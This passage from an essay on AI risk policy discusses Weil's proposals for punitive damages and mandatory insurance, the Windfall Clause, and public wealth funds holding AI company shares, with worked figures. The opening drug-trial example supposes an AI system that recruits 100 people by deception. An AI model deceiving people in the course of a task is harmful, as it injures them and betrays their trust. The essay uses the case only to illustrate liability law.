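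Weil proposes punitive damages for near misses. In his drug trial example, the system recruits 100 people by deception, and each suffers $100,000 of harm, $10 million in all. A jury decides that using the system also created a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each victim would receive another $20 million in punitive damages.

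That sum depends heavily on the jury's estimate. If the true chance were 0.02 per cent, the right total would be $200 million. Weil replies that regulators have to make similar guesses, and that a jury would know more because it would have seen how the system failed. The law is a larger obstacle, because American courts usually require malice or recklessness for punitive damages. The Supreme Court also said in 2003 that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, and Weil's would be 200 times.

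Weil would also require developers to carry more insurance the more dangerous their model's abilities could be. An insurer that might lose billions would examine the model before its release, and a developer that had neither insurance nor enough money of its own could not release it. This would work well for accidents costing a few billion dollars, but it would amount to a ban where there was a risk of a trillion-dollar disaster, since no insurer could cover that. Weil rejects the approach taken with nuclear power, where the law caps the industry's liability, because engineers know how to make a reactor safe and nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI safe. He thinks developers should bear the risk of the worst outcomes until that changes.

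### Sharing the gains in advance

Even if nobody could pay for a disaster afterwards, the people exposed to it can still receive something beforehand. *The Windfall Clause*, a 2020 report by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford, proposes that AI companies sign a binding promise to give away part of their profits if those profits become enormous. A company might agree because the promise costs it nothing unless it makes such profits. The money could go to people anywhere, including the girl in Azerbaijan.

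In the report's illustration, a company gives nothing on profits up to 0.1 per cent of the world's yearly output, 1 per cent on profits between that level and 1 per cent of output, 20 per cent on profits between 1 and 10 per cent of output, and half of anything above that. World output is about $120 trillion, so payments would begin once yearly profit passed $120 billion. A company earning $75 billion a year, roughly what Anthropic's valuation requires, would give nothing. One earning $500 billion would give $3.8 billion, less than 50 cents for each person on earth. One earning $2 trillion would give about $171 billion, or $21 each.

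The clause therefore offers little unless one company becomes richer than any in history. Such a promise also needs to be hard for the company to undo. OpenAI once capped its investors' returns, with anything above the cap going to its nonprofit parent, but it dropped the cap when it reorganised in 2025.

A public fund that owns shares would start earlier, because its value rises as soon as investors expect profits. In October 2025, Anthropic listed national funds with stakes in AI among the policies governments might consider if AI changes the economy very quickly. In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund that would give every American citizen a stake in AI's growth. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil money since 1982.

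If an American fund held 5 per cent of Anthropic and OpenAI, or about $138 billion of shares, and paid out 4 per cent of its value each year, each American would receive about $16 a year. At the value that American agencies put on preventing a death, $16 compensates for a yearly risk of dying of about one in 800,000. If the companies became ten times as valuable, the payment would be $160, but the girl in Azerbaijan would still get nothing from a fund for Americans. The government would also have a conflict of interest as a regulator, because it would lose money whenever it did something that lowered the companies' share prices, such as delaying a dangerous model.

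For people who think the danger is much greater than one in 800,000 a year, safer systems are worth far more than dividends. A 1 per cent risk of extinction within twenty years is equivalent to each person losing about $6,500 a year, so halving the risk would be worth about $3,250 a year to each person exposed. That is about 200 times the $16, and the girl in Azerbaijan would benefit as much as anyone in America.
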